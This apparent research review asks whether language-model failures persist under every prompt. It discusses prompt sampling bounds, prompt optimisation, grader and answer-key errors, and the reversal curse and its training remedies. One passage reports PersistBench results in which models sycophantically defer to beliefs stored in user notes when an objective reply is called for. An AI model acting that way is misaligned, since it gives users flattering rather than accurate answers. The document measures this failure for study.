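The calculation assumes that one answer is enough to tell whether a prompt works. Because models sample their answers, trying each prompt once bounds only the average chance of a right answer, and individual prompts can differ widely from that average. Sampling more answers from each prompt would show those differences, but it wouldn't test any new prompts.

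The bound also covers only prompts that the source can produce. A program that only rewords questions will never tell a model to spell out the word before counting its letters. That instruction is on a higher rung of the ladder of context changes, so sixty failed rewordings are no evidence about whether it would work.

### Sixty prompts that amount to six

The rule requires independent draws, and paraphrases from one generator are rarely independent. If the generator makes sixty prompts by rewording six templates ten times each, and all the rewordings of a template succeed or fail together, the experiment has only six independent trials. Solving (1 − p)^6 = 0.05 then gives an upper bound on p of 39 percent, compared with 5 percent for sixty independent prompts.

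Answers to paraphrases tend to agree. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared nine models with human survey respondents. On one set of questions about values, people gave the same answer across paraphrases about 85 percent of the time. One model, Scout, did so about 90 percent of the time, and the other eight always did. Value questions have no right answer, so these figures don't measure errors. But when a model answers every paraphrase alike, testing a second paraphrase adds no information.

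Swapping the examples in a prompt can have just as little effect. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), researchers showed models two examples of a kind of visual question and asked how many of 100 new ones they would get right. The average prediction was 84.5 percent when a model had answered both examples correctly, and 84.2 percent when it had answered one or neither correctly. Changing the examples did improve how well the predictions identified the harder of two kinds of question, from 52 percent of pairs with the original examples to between 58 and 68 percent with others. That is still poor, so models need to be tested for weaknesses, not just asked about them.

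Prompts written by several people and models, at different levels of variation, would be a much stronger test than a longer list from one generator.

### Searching instead of sampling

Drawing prompts at random is an inefficient way to find a rare prompt that works. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues, 2026) used a directed search. In each round, the target model answers a full set of training questions using the current prompt. A second model diagnoses the wrong answers, and a program groups the diagnoses into recurring topics. An optimiser model then reads the resulting report, along with those from earlier rounds, and revises the prompt.

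The target was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. With GPT-5 as the optimiser, its score on new questions rose from 55.5 to 68.4 percent on HotPotQA, where an answer requires combining several passages, from 58.1 to 70.5 percent on a mathematics test, and from 72.3 to 84.0 percent on financial calculations. On HotPotQA and the financial task, scores improved mostly early on, then levelled off while the prompts kept getting longer.

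The researchers also counted how many rounds in a row each failure topic stayed active. In mathematics, the topics that lasted longest included calculation errors and misused definitions. In finance, they included choosing the wrong formula and misreading timing conventions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues suggest that prompting alone may not overcome some of these failures.

That is plausible, but a topic covers many questions. It can remain through every round while the individual questions change, so its persistence doesn't show that any single failure occurs regardless of context. The prompts also aren't independent, because each is a revision of the last.

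The apparent limit of prompting also depends on which optimiser is used. With three rival optimisers, also run with GPT-5, GPT-4.1 scored 46.2, 47.6 and 61.6 percent on the same mathematics test. Someone who had run only the weakest of them might have taken 46 percent for the limit. Differences in set-up explain part of the gap, since two of the rivals started from lower scores.

### When the grader causes the failure

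On HotPotQA, the failure topics that persisted longest included copying too much or too little of a passage, giving a name in the wrong form, and answering at the wrong level of detail. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' conclusion that the most persistent failures were deeper reasoning errors. Their improved prompt told the model to return "100" when the passage contained "approximately 100". A model that keeps "approximately" has understood the passage, but a strict scoring rule would reject its answer under every prompt that lacks this instruction.

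*Flaw or Artifact?* found that rigid scoring can make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. The HotPotQA case suggests that it can also distort results in the opposite direction. If the scorer rejects right answers often enough because of how the model phrases them, the model looks unable to answer the question. Researchers should therefore read the rejected answers before calling a failure context-invariant.

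The scoring in *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls for similar care. The researchers tested 18 models for two failures that can occur when a chatbot keeps notes about its user and receives them with every new question. One is leakage, where irrelevant notes affect an answer, and the other is sycophancy, where the model defers to a belief in the notes even though the question calls for an objective reply. The median failure rates were 53 percent for leakage and 97.8 percent for sycophancy. The failures were consistent across paraphrases of the questions and across system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect structural properties of how models use stored notes.

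A test case counted as failed if any of its three responses failed. If every response had the same independent chance of failing, the 53 percent failure rate for test cases would correspond to only 22 percent for single responses, and the 97.8 percent rate to 72 percent. Showing that a failure is context-invariant requires the opposite standard, because a single prompt that works disproves it. The test cases also came from a search for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, so the rates are higher than an ordinary user would see.

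Above all, the notes stayed in the context while the wording around them changed. Swapping notes at random between test cases reduced leakage by a factor of 2 to 12. Including only notes that met a strict cut-off for similarity to the question reduced average leakage from 50 percent to zero and sycophancy from 88 to 14 percent. Changing the context therefore removed most of the errors that had survived rewording, but the strict cut-off also raised failures to use helpful notes from 20 to 97 percent.

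### A different prompt or a different problem

Some experiments that seem to vary the prompt actually vary the problem. The best known uses a puzzle called Alice in Wonderland, released in May 2024. For example, if Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too.

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave models four versions of a problem that differed only in the numbers. They used three types of prompt: a plain one, one that encouraged careful thinking, and one that allowed only the final number. They ran each combination at least 30 times. Under all three prompt types, OpenAI's GPT-4 was right nearly every time on one version and almost never on another. Its average was 48 percent, far from its score on either of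 those versions.

Changing the numbers in the puzzle creates a new question with its own right answer, so it isn't a prompt variation. GPT-4's success on one version therefore doesn't show that any prompt works on another. But it is evidence about the underlying skill, as are the control questions. When asked about the same family, models reliably worked out how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are in total, which is also the answer to the original puzzle. Nezhurina and colleagues infer that the models could do each step but didn't recognise the same structure in every version. They describe the reasoning as present but fragile, which is close to the access view.

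The evidence that no prompt would have worked on GPT-4's worst version is weak. With three failures in three prompt types, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of prompt types that would work is 63 percent. GPT-4 was run 60 times on each prompt, which measures those three prompts precisely but gives very little information about how a fourth would do.

Later models did better. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70 percent on newer versions of the puzzle, and their scores varied little, although their training data may have included similar puzzles. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, scored 59 percent on a version about friends, and its score still varied widely when the numbers in the puzzle changed.

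### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a larger test from Google, combines both kinds of change. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Each family has one original and three variants that alter the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

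The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When scoring required consistently correct answers across a family, they averaged 85.8 percent, and the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent. When one correct answer was enough, all five reached 100 percent.

Random errors could explain most of that drop without any fixed blind spots. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with errors scattered at random, gives four right answers in a row 89 percent of the time. All five models also succeeded at least once on every family. A model could still have failed every time on a particular picture, because its success might have come from a variant with different objects.

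Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the remaining errors, and extra thinking helped far less there than on text and symbols. This makes sense if the model misreads the image at the start, since any further steps then build on the mistake. Perception is therefore a better place than letter counting to look for failures that come from the model's weights and that no prompt can prevent.

An original question passed the exam's filter only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026. By November, the best models answered nearly all the resulting questions correctly. This doesn't show that new training repaired blind spots in the older models, because some of the original failures were probably bad luck and would have vanished on a second attempt by the same models. A question that all five models got right 97 percent of the time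 would still have passed the filter 46 percent of the time, since one wrong answer in twenty tries was enough.

Persistent failures are more plausible on harder visual tests. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks, while three people averaged 96 percent. But each task had only five problems, and zero out of five is compatible with a success rate of up to 45 percent on problems of that kind. The six models also tended to succeed on different problems.

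In an early round of testing for *HumanSightBench* (2026), every model failed the same 61.8 percent of the counting questions. The paper reasonably treats shared failures as better evidence of a common limitation than one model's errors. But the models may have learned from much of the same data, and nobody has shown that these failures persist across prompts.

### Is the reference answer right?

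Questions that every model fails are also more likely than others to have a wrong answer in the key. If the key is wrong, a model that consistently gives the correct answer will be marked wrong under every wording, with every example and after any amount of thinking, so the result will look exactly like a context-invariant failure.

Errors in reference answers can be common. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. In 16, the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. The reviewers had picked questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the rate may be lower elsewhere in the exam.

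Even a much lower rate of errors in the answer key would matter, because those errors make up a larger share of apparent failures as models improve. Suppose 20 answers in a key of 1,000 are wrong, and a model fails 30 of the other questions under every prompt. If it always answers those 20 correctly, it will appear to have 50 context-invariant failures, and 40 percent of them will be due to errors in the key. If a newer model fails only 10 of the other questions, that share rises to two thirds.

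An answer key can be right even when people disagree with it, though. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgement, and on its real scenes GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category. When both human participants missed a question, the researchers rechecked the label by hand, and it was right every time. To find out whether a key is wrong, someone has to work through the disputed question.

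### What a little training brings out

A small amount of training can help test whether a model has an ability that the prompts tried failed to elicit. If training on other questions makes the model correctly answer the one it had failed, it probably had most of the skill already, because so little training is unlikely to have built it. The training data must leave out the test question and close copies of it, or the model may learn the answer from them.

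Nezhurina and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had scored close to zero on the Alice puzzle, and trained it on many instances of the puzzle mixed with general instructions. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent on most versions, and it also did well when Bob replaced Alice. But its accuracy collapsed on a closely related puzzle featuring both Alice and Bob. Without that last test, the training would have seemed to unlock a general skill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the puzzle became public, showed the same pattern, which led the researchers to suspect that the puzzle had leaked into its training data.

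Training on unrelated material is a cleaner test. Developers had trained some models of about 32 billion weights on modest collections of worked reasoning unrelated to the Alice puzzle. On three newer versions of the puzzle, most of the reasoning models of that size averaged between 30 and 60 percent, while the largest conventional models stayed well below 20 percent. This improvement did not require training on examples of the puzzle. Such training also makes a model write out its reasoning at length, so part of the gain may come from the longer reasoning.

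A failed probe proves less than a successful one. Two of these models, s1.1-32B and a version distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model, were built from Alibaba's Qwen models of the same size, but on the puzzle about friends the first scored 70 percent and the second 0.3 percent.

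## The reversal curse

The reversal curse is a failure in which a model trained on "A is B" can't produce A when asked about B. It is the best-known failure that researchers have studied by training models on invented facts. This method ensures they know the training text contained the answer, which they usually can't tell when a model fails a question under every prompt tried.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name. One of its examples is an invented person, Daphne Barrington, who directed a virtual reality work called "A Journey Through Time". A model trained on sentences that begin with her name can learn what she directed, but when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", it gives the wrong name.

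### What next-token training changes

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. For next-token prediction, the loss is the sum, over the tokens of a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each one. If A and B are single tokens, the loss on "A is B" is

loss = −log P(A) − log P("is" | A) − log P(B | "A is")

The last term gets smaller as the model gives B a higher probability after "A is". Minimizing the first term makes A more likely at the start of a text. A question about B depends on P(A | "B is"), which is not in the sum. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* that if a always comes before b in the text, training raises p(b|a) but guarantees nothing about p(a|b).

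Probability theory doesn't require this gap. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common names, and each starts with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the one that goes with this film. Training raises that chance to 1 for Daphne Barrington and leaves the other names alone. By Bayes' rule,

P(Daphne | film) = (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 999 × 0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.5

So anyone who kept all these probabilities consistent would go from 0.1 percent to about 50 percent on the reverse question without studying it. But a language model computes a separate distribution for each context, and nothing in its training forces those distributions to agree.

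Learning a fact in one direction doesn't improve the other, even though all contexts share the same weights. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this is because each update depends only on the prediction it is correcting. For example, an update might change the model's representation of Daphne Barrington to include her film without changing its representation of the film to include her, although it would make sense to change both.

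*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) proves a version of this for a one-layer transformer with its attention held fixed. Such a model amounts to a table W, where the entry W[y, x] is how strongly token x supports y as the next token. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" increases W[Bob, Alice]. The question about Bob's wife uses W[Alice, Bob], and forward training leaves that entry no higher than the entries for all the other wives.

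### Thirty invented facts

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, paired them at random and sorted them into three sets of 30 facts. One set always put the name first and another always put the description first. The third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, in the hope that the model would learn that such facts are reversible. Every fact came in 30 paraphrases per order. After training OpenAI's GPT-3 on all this, the researchers tested each fact from the first two sets with ten new prompts in each direction. The largest version of GPT-3 scored as follows:

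| Order in training | Asked for the description, given the name | Asked for the name, given the description |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

The right-hand column gives a fairer comparison than the bottom row, because both of its figures come from questions that ask for a name. Accuracy was 96.7 percent when the question followed the order used in training and zero when it reversed that order. The usual summary compares the two figures in the bottom row, 96.7 percent in the trained order and 0.1 percent in reverse. That is slightly unfair because the scoring required an exact match, and a short name is easier to match than a long description.

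A model can answer wrongly and still give the right answer a raised probability, so the researchers also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random wrong one. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the random one, or roughly 3 in 100,000 for each. None of twelve training runs, across four model sizes, showed a significant difference. The right name was slightly less likely than the random one in eleven of the twelve runs, but all the runs used the same 30 facts, so they aren't twelve independent results.

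The probabilities are more useful than the accuracy for judging whether the failure holds across all prompts. After ten failed prompts on a single fact, the upper bound on the share of rewordings that work is still 26 percent. But a rewording that came close to working should have raised the average probability of the right name, and there was no sign of that.

Berglund and colleagues also tried larger and smaller models, Meta's Llama models, and a set of facts more than three times as large with 100 paraphrases each, but none of these changes helped. They then trained Llama models on instructions instead of facts. The models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time when the training sentence put the question first ("Answer this question with this answer"), but below 7 percent when it put the answer first, a score the researchers attribute to chance.

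The same GPT-3 models could reverse a fact when it was stated in the prompt. With the sentence and three worked examples in the prompt, every model size scored 100 percent in both directions, except that the smallest scored 96.67 percent in one.

### Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son

To test whether the curse affects real-world knowledge, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It answered correctly 79 percent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it to name a child of each parent. They asked each question ten times, partly because GPT-4 might name a sibling, and counted a success if any answer was the celebrity. GPT-4 succeeded for 33 percent of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise as her son.

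The second percentage covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in the other direction, so on those pairs GPT-4 was right 100 percent of the time in that direction and 33 percent in reverse.

Not all of the remaining 67 percent are context-invariant failures, however. Berglund and colleagues say performance seemed to depend on the prompt and a slight change might improve it. Their prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" when it didn't know, and included an example, which may have discouraged some correct guesses. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving information about individuals. Llama models without that kind of training showed the same gap, so caution can't fully explain it.

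A bigger problem is that nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text put the parent first. If the loss argument is right, the model should do better on parents whose names often come before their child's. Song lyrics are a cleaner test because people nearly always write them in one order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 which line of the American national anthem comes after the one about the flag still being there, and it answered correctly. When they asked for the line before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", it gave the line two before instead.

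### Word order or logic?

One could suspect that a model fails these questions because it doesn't understand that "mother" and "son" are two sides of one relation. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated that explanation from word order by training small models from scratch on made-up families. After "A is the father of B", they could ask two questions:

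- "Who is the son of A?" requires the opposite relation, but the model still goes from A to B.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the relation word from the training sentence, but the model must go from B to A.

Under good training conditions, the models scored above 95 percent on questions like the one about the son, but they did far worse when they had to go from B to A. The same gap appeared for symmetric relations such as friendship, where reversing the sentence doesn't require a different word for the relation. The models had learned how fathers relate to sons, so their difficulty was with the order.

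The training text stated facts about people's jobs in both orders, as in "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A", and accuracy on these facts was nearly the same in both directions. Training on both orders removes the failure, but the model is hardly inferring the reversed fact, because the training text already states it.

Training a model on other facts in both directions doesn't help it reverse facts it has seen in only one. Berglund and colleagues used their third set to try to teach reversal by example, and it failed. Golovneva and colleagues ran a larger test with pairs of code words. The training text included every forward statement and half of the reversed ones, and a standard model scored zero on the reversed statements that were left out.

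### Training on text backwards

Since ordinary text doesn't state every fact in both orders, Golovneva and colleagues generated the missing order automatically. They trained their model on each text twice, once as written and once with its pieces in reverse. When reversed, a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth starts with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to" and ends with "born was Cruise". To predict "Cruise" at the end, the model has to use his mother's name, so the loss now includes the missing term.

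The size of the pieces matters. Reversing word by word worked on the code-word test when names had two words (95.8 percent) and almost never when they had five (2.0 percent). Keeping each name whole gave 100 percent for both. The same pattern appeared when a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights learned invented facts of the kind Berglund and colleagues had used:

| Training method | Name from description, after name-first training | Description from name, after description-first training |
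|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Reversed, with names kept whole | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Reversed in random pieces of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Keeping names whole let the model produce names but not descriptions. The longer random pieces could hold a whole description.

Even this repair depended on the form of the question. With biographies of invented people, models trained backwards gave the right full name about 99 percent of the time when the question listed all six of the person's details, but close to zero percent when it gave only the birth date. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the details, so the models apparently learned to predict it from all of them together.

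Results from realistic training are more modest. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, training backwards raised the success rate at naming a celebrity, given the parent, from 3.9 to 10.4 percent, counting the best of ten tries. The comparison model used the same amount of computation and twice as much original text.

Ma and colleagues found a remedy that uses no reversed facts. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on sentences about 100 random couples, such as one naming Alice's husband as Bob. They also included two statements that seem to add no information, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Accuracy on reversed questions, such as who Bob's wife is, rose from zero to about 50 percent.

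The table W shows how this can happen. The extra statements force W[Alice, Alice] and W[Bob, Bob] to be positive. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends in this model towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that favours simple patterns. Take a stripped-down table in which those two entries and W[Bob, Alice] all equal 1, and call the unknown W[Alice, Bob] x. For x between 0 and 1,

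nuclear norm = √(x² − 2x + 5)

This is about 2.24 at x = 0 and falls to 2 at x = 1, so the simplest table includes the reverse link. Without the extra statements, only W[Bob, Alice] must be 1, and the smallest table has zeros everywhere else.

The trick is fragile in a real model. It stopped working when "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced the sentence about Alice's husband. Accuracy was close to 100 percent when the names were one-token numbers and about 10 percent when they were three tokens long. The model also tended to copy, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Still, the result shows that the loss argument can be overstated. The loss on "A is B" does not favour the reverse, but a left-to-right model can sometimes learn the reverse from text that never states it.

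### Filling in blanks

Other remedies change the training task. Lv and colleagues compared two tasks on the same invented facts using GLM, a model that can train either on next-token prediction or on filling in blanks using the text on both sides. After next-token training, two sizes of GLM scored zero on reversed questions. After blank-filling, the smaller scored 88 percent and the larger 74 percent. A similar method adapted for Llama raised its score by about 70 points.

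Masked diffusion models learn this way from the start. They learn to restore randomly hidden tokens in a text, and they write by filling in blanks in any order. Hiding A in "A is B" forces the model to predict A from B, but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't fully explain why these models should escape the curse. The model has practised filling in "____ is B", but the reverse question, "B is ____", has the blank on the other side.

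Their explanation for a one-layer model splits the support that B gives to A into two factors:

support = α × Y[A, B]

Y[A, B] is the stored link from B to A, and it does not depend on B's position. The attention α, which depends on position, determines how much of that link reaches the blank. Suppose Y is 6. If α is 0.5 when the blank comes before B and 0.3 when it comes after, the support for A is 3 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Training on the first arrangement increases Y, so it also helps with the second.

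Jeon and colleagues tested this on pairs of letters that always appeared in one order during training. One-layer diffusion models scored 34 to 56 percent in the reverse order, while comparable left-to-right models scored zero. Results also depended on how the model encoded position, as the theory predicts. On ten-token sequences, reverse accuracy was 11.5 percent with a method that mixes position into the stored link, 43.1 percent with the method most current models use, and 99.8 percent with one that only adjusts attention by distance.

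In LLaDA, a large diffusion model, training in one order steadily raised the probability of the correct reverse answer, though this remained lower than the probability of the forward answer. Zhu and colleagues found almost no gap between the two directions in a small diffusion model, but they describe their training method as immature. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses in which diffusion models still made reversal errors. Suggested causes include names split into fragments and training data that favours one direction.

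### One fact or two entries

A model that answers in both directions might store the fact once, or store one entry for getting B from A and another for getting A from B. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines the internals of repaired models to find out which.

One study compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that use blanks. The first was BERT's method of filling in gaps. The second kept a left-to-right model but placed a copy of the fact with a blank in it before the full fact, so that "____ is B" came just before "A is B". To write A, the model had to work it out from the B it had already read. Many facts in the training data appeared in both directions, but the test used facts that had appeared only forwards.

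Next-token training scored close to zero throughout. The two blank-filling methods did better, until the researchers removed one ingredient:

| Test facts | BERT's method | Left-to-right with a blanked copy | Same methods, but A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, training still hid B and the word for the relation, and BERT's method still had access to the text on both sides. The only change was that training no longer required recovering A. Accuracy fell to zero on all three sets, so seeing text in both directions does not remove the curse. The left-to-right model had to produce A in the full version of each fact, but it could copy A from a few tokens earlier, so it did not learn to produce A from B.

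In a finer test on the simple symbols, the left-to-right model had some success with any scheme that sometimes hid A, but BERT's method worked reliably only when training hid both A and B. This may help explain why one study found BERT immune to the curse while another, cited by Golovneva and colleagues, found that similar models were not.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity just before they answered a forward question and just before they answered its reverse. They measured cosine distance, which is small when two patterns of activity point the same way, and averaged it over 20 facts. In both kinds of repaired model, the forward and reverse patterns stayed far apart. In the model repaired with BERT's method, they were about as far apart as the patterns for unrelated facts.

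This evidence is weaker than it may appear. The answer to the forward question is B and the answer to the reverse question is A, so the activity just before the answer should differ somewhat even if both draw on the same record.

The next analysis partly deals with that objection. Two patterns can be far apart and still differ in a regular way, as when the step from "man" to "king" in a model's word vectors resembles the step from "woman" to "queen". If a model had a general operation for reversing facts, the step from a fact to its reverse should be recognisable. Coda-Forno and colleagues calculated these steps and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish them from steps between a fact and some other fact. For the left-to-right model, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from steps to unrelated facts. With BERT's method, it mainly confused them with steps to other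 facts about the same A.

The paper concludes that the two directions are stored as separate entries, but acknowledges that a linear probe would miss a more complicated rule for reversal. The distances indicate that the left-to-right model groups facts about the same A more tightly, but the paper's conclusion attributes the tighter grouping to BERT's method.

Separate entries are compatible with Jeon and colleagues' theory, even though in that theory forward and reverse questions use the same stored link. Their forward question is "____ is B" and their reverse question is "B is ____", and both use the link from B to A. The question "A is ____" needs another entry in the table, Y[B, A]. Both accounts therefore give a fact two entries, and both require training to build the one from B to A. Attempts to edit facts inside a model also suggest separate entries. *Factual Access States in Diffusion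 Language Models* notes that an edit can change the forward answer without changing the reverse answer.

Ma and colleagues' model answered about half the reverse questions about couples, even though it never had to produce Alice from Bob during training. So practice at recovering A was necessary for the methods that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested, but not for every kind of training.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that the curse arises because transformers don't tie the different appearances of a person or thing into one stable concept, so its representations are inconsistent and entangled with those of other things. Their model, which used a different design, overcame the curse without special data or attention to later text. If they are right, training on reversed sentences addresses only one effect of a more general weakness.

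### Choosing from a list of names

The evidence from invented facts supports the view that the failure lies in the weights. Rewording the prompt didn't help, larger models did no better, and every remedy so far changes the training. However, as with Plato and Aristotle, the models could reverse the fact when it was in the prompt, so they lacked only a stored link from B to A.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, tested a context that reveals much less. They trained six open models on invented facts that put the name before the description, then gave them a description and asked for the name. The models scored between 0.3 and 3.9 percent without options, and between 65 and 78 percent when they could choose from four names, where guessing would give 25 percent.

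The models probably used the forward link. When Lin and colleagues asked four of them to recall a relevant fact before choosing, the recalled facts started with a name between 82 and 97 percent of the time. A model can take each name in turn, recall what that person did and compare it with the question. This is close to the Bayes calculation for Daphne Barrington, with four candidates.

Models trained on text that put the description before the name support this explanation. Without options, they gave the right name 85 to 94 percent of the time. When they had to choose from four names, including the right one, their accuracy fell to between 22 and 31 percent, about the same as guessing. Starting from the names did not help, because the models had learned the link only from description to name.

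This result partly supports the access view. A model that fails the reverse question under every rewording may still store the fact in a form that lets it answer once it has a set of candidates. A prompt listing all 30 invented people would be fair, because someone who didn't know the answer could write it. For Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, the list would have to include a large share of the world's celebrities, unless the model could narrow it down by reasoning before it answers.

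## Whether a fact the model cannot give is missing or hard to reach

When a model gets a real fact wrong, researchers usually can't tell whether its weights never stored the fact or the question failed to elicit it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by showing models the text that each fact probably came from.

### One fact, ten prompts

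The WikiProfile test contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten prompts for each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two of the prompts for this fact imitate the training text. One gives the Wikipedia article up to the words "along with bassist" and lets the model continue, and the other gives the same passage and then asks for the bassist's name.

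Four more prompts are ordinary questions without the passage. The direct question asks who the bassist was, and the reverse question asks which band he formed. Each comes in two wordings. The last four prompts are multiple-choice versions of these.

Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered each prompt eight times with thinking and eight times without. The score g(q) is the share of gradable answers that were right. The two definitions are:

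- **Encoded:** g(q) > 0.5 on at least one of the two training-like prompts, without thinking.
- **Known:** g(q) > 0.5 on all four ordinary questions.

The encoding test rules out thinking because a model could use it to work out the answer from other facts. Together, the definitions give five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each:

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
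|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95 and 98 percent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts even though they had encoded them. With thinking, that share was 11 to 12 percent.

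The definitions make recall look somewhat worse than it is. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in at least one of two tries, but it counts as known only if the model succeeds in all four. GPT-5 passed both direct wordings for 82.9 percent of encoded facts, both reverse wordings for 74 percent, and all four for about 65 percent, so it failed at least one wording in each direction for only about 8 percent. For most of the encoded facts that counted as not known, it passed both wordings in one direction.

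Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve what it can recall. Their figures for Google's open Gemma 3 models don't really support this. Of the facts each model had encoded, the smallest recalled 6 percent without thinking and the largest 47 percent. Recall failures did rise from 13 percent of all facts in the smallest model to 32 percent in the largest, but the largest had encoded five times as many facts.

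### Rare facts and reverse questions

Recall failures were much more common for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues used page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training text. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6 percent of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3 percent in the second. Researchers have usually attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of capacity, but these figures make that explanation doubtful for the strongest models.

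Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 did nine points worse, a much smaller decline than the drop to zero that Berglund and colleagues found with invented facts, probably because many real facts appear on the web in both orders. The gap disappeared in multiple choice, where nine models did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both.

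Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between questions that followed Wikipedia's phrasing and more conversational ones, and found no significant difference in any of them after correcting for the number of tests. But these tests compared overall success rates, which can hide differences on single facts. If one wording works for facts 1 to 70 out of 100 and another works for facts 31 to 100, both score 70 percent, even though the model answers 60 of the facts correctly with only one of the wordings.

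### What the Wikipedia passage can show

For a direct question, the encoding test is good evidence for the access view. The passage about Love and Money is a permitted context because someone could write it without knowing the bassist's name. If a model gives the name after reading the passage but not when asked the question alone, its failure is not context-invariant. But a hundred words about a band also narrow down the plausible answers, so the model may have guessed some of the facts that count as encoded.

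The test can't do the same for reverse questions, because the passage names the band. It shows that the weights let the model recall the bassist from the band, but not whether they let it recall the band from the bassist. Calderon and colleagues argue that the multiple-choice results provide this missing evidence, since a model that lacked the reverse link should struggle even when given options. But as in Lin and colleagues' tests with invented names, a model could instead check each band on the list using only the forward link.

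Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that whether a model can give a fact can depend on the format of the question. They followed 230 simple facts, such as capitals and official languages, through the training of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. They asked for each fact in six formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank and multiple choice. If the model stored each fact in one place, then once it could give a fact in one format, it should have been able to give it in every other format it had already mastered. It failed to do so in 47.9 percent of the cases they could test.

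They also searched four other models for small sets of components that mattered for one fact in one format. In one typical set of results, switching these off lowered accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89 percent. It changed accuracy by at most 8 percent on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. A fact can therefore be missing for one kind of question and present for another.

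### The same facts in the context and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash new facts in two ways. They either put the facts in its context or fine-tuned it on them, which means training its weights further. They then tested what it could infer:

| Inference | Facts in the context | Facts only in the weights |
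|---|---|---|
| Reversing a fact about an invented celebrity | Nearly always right | Nearly always wrong |
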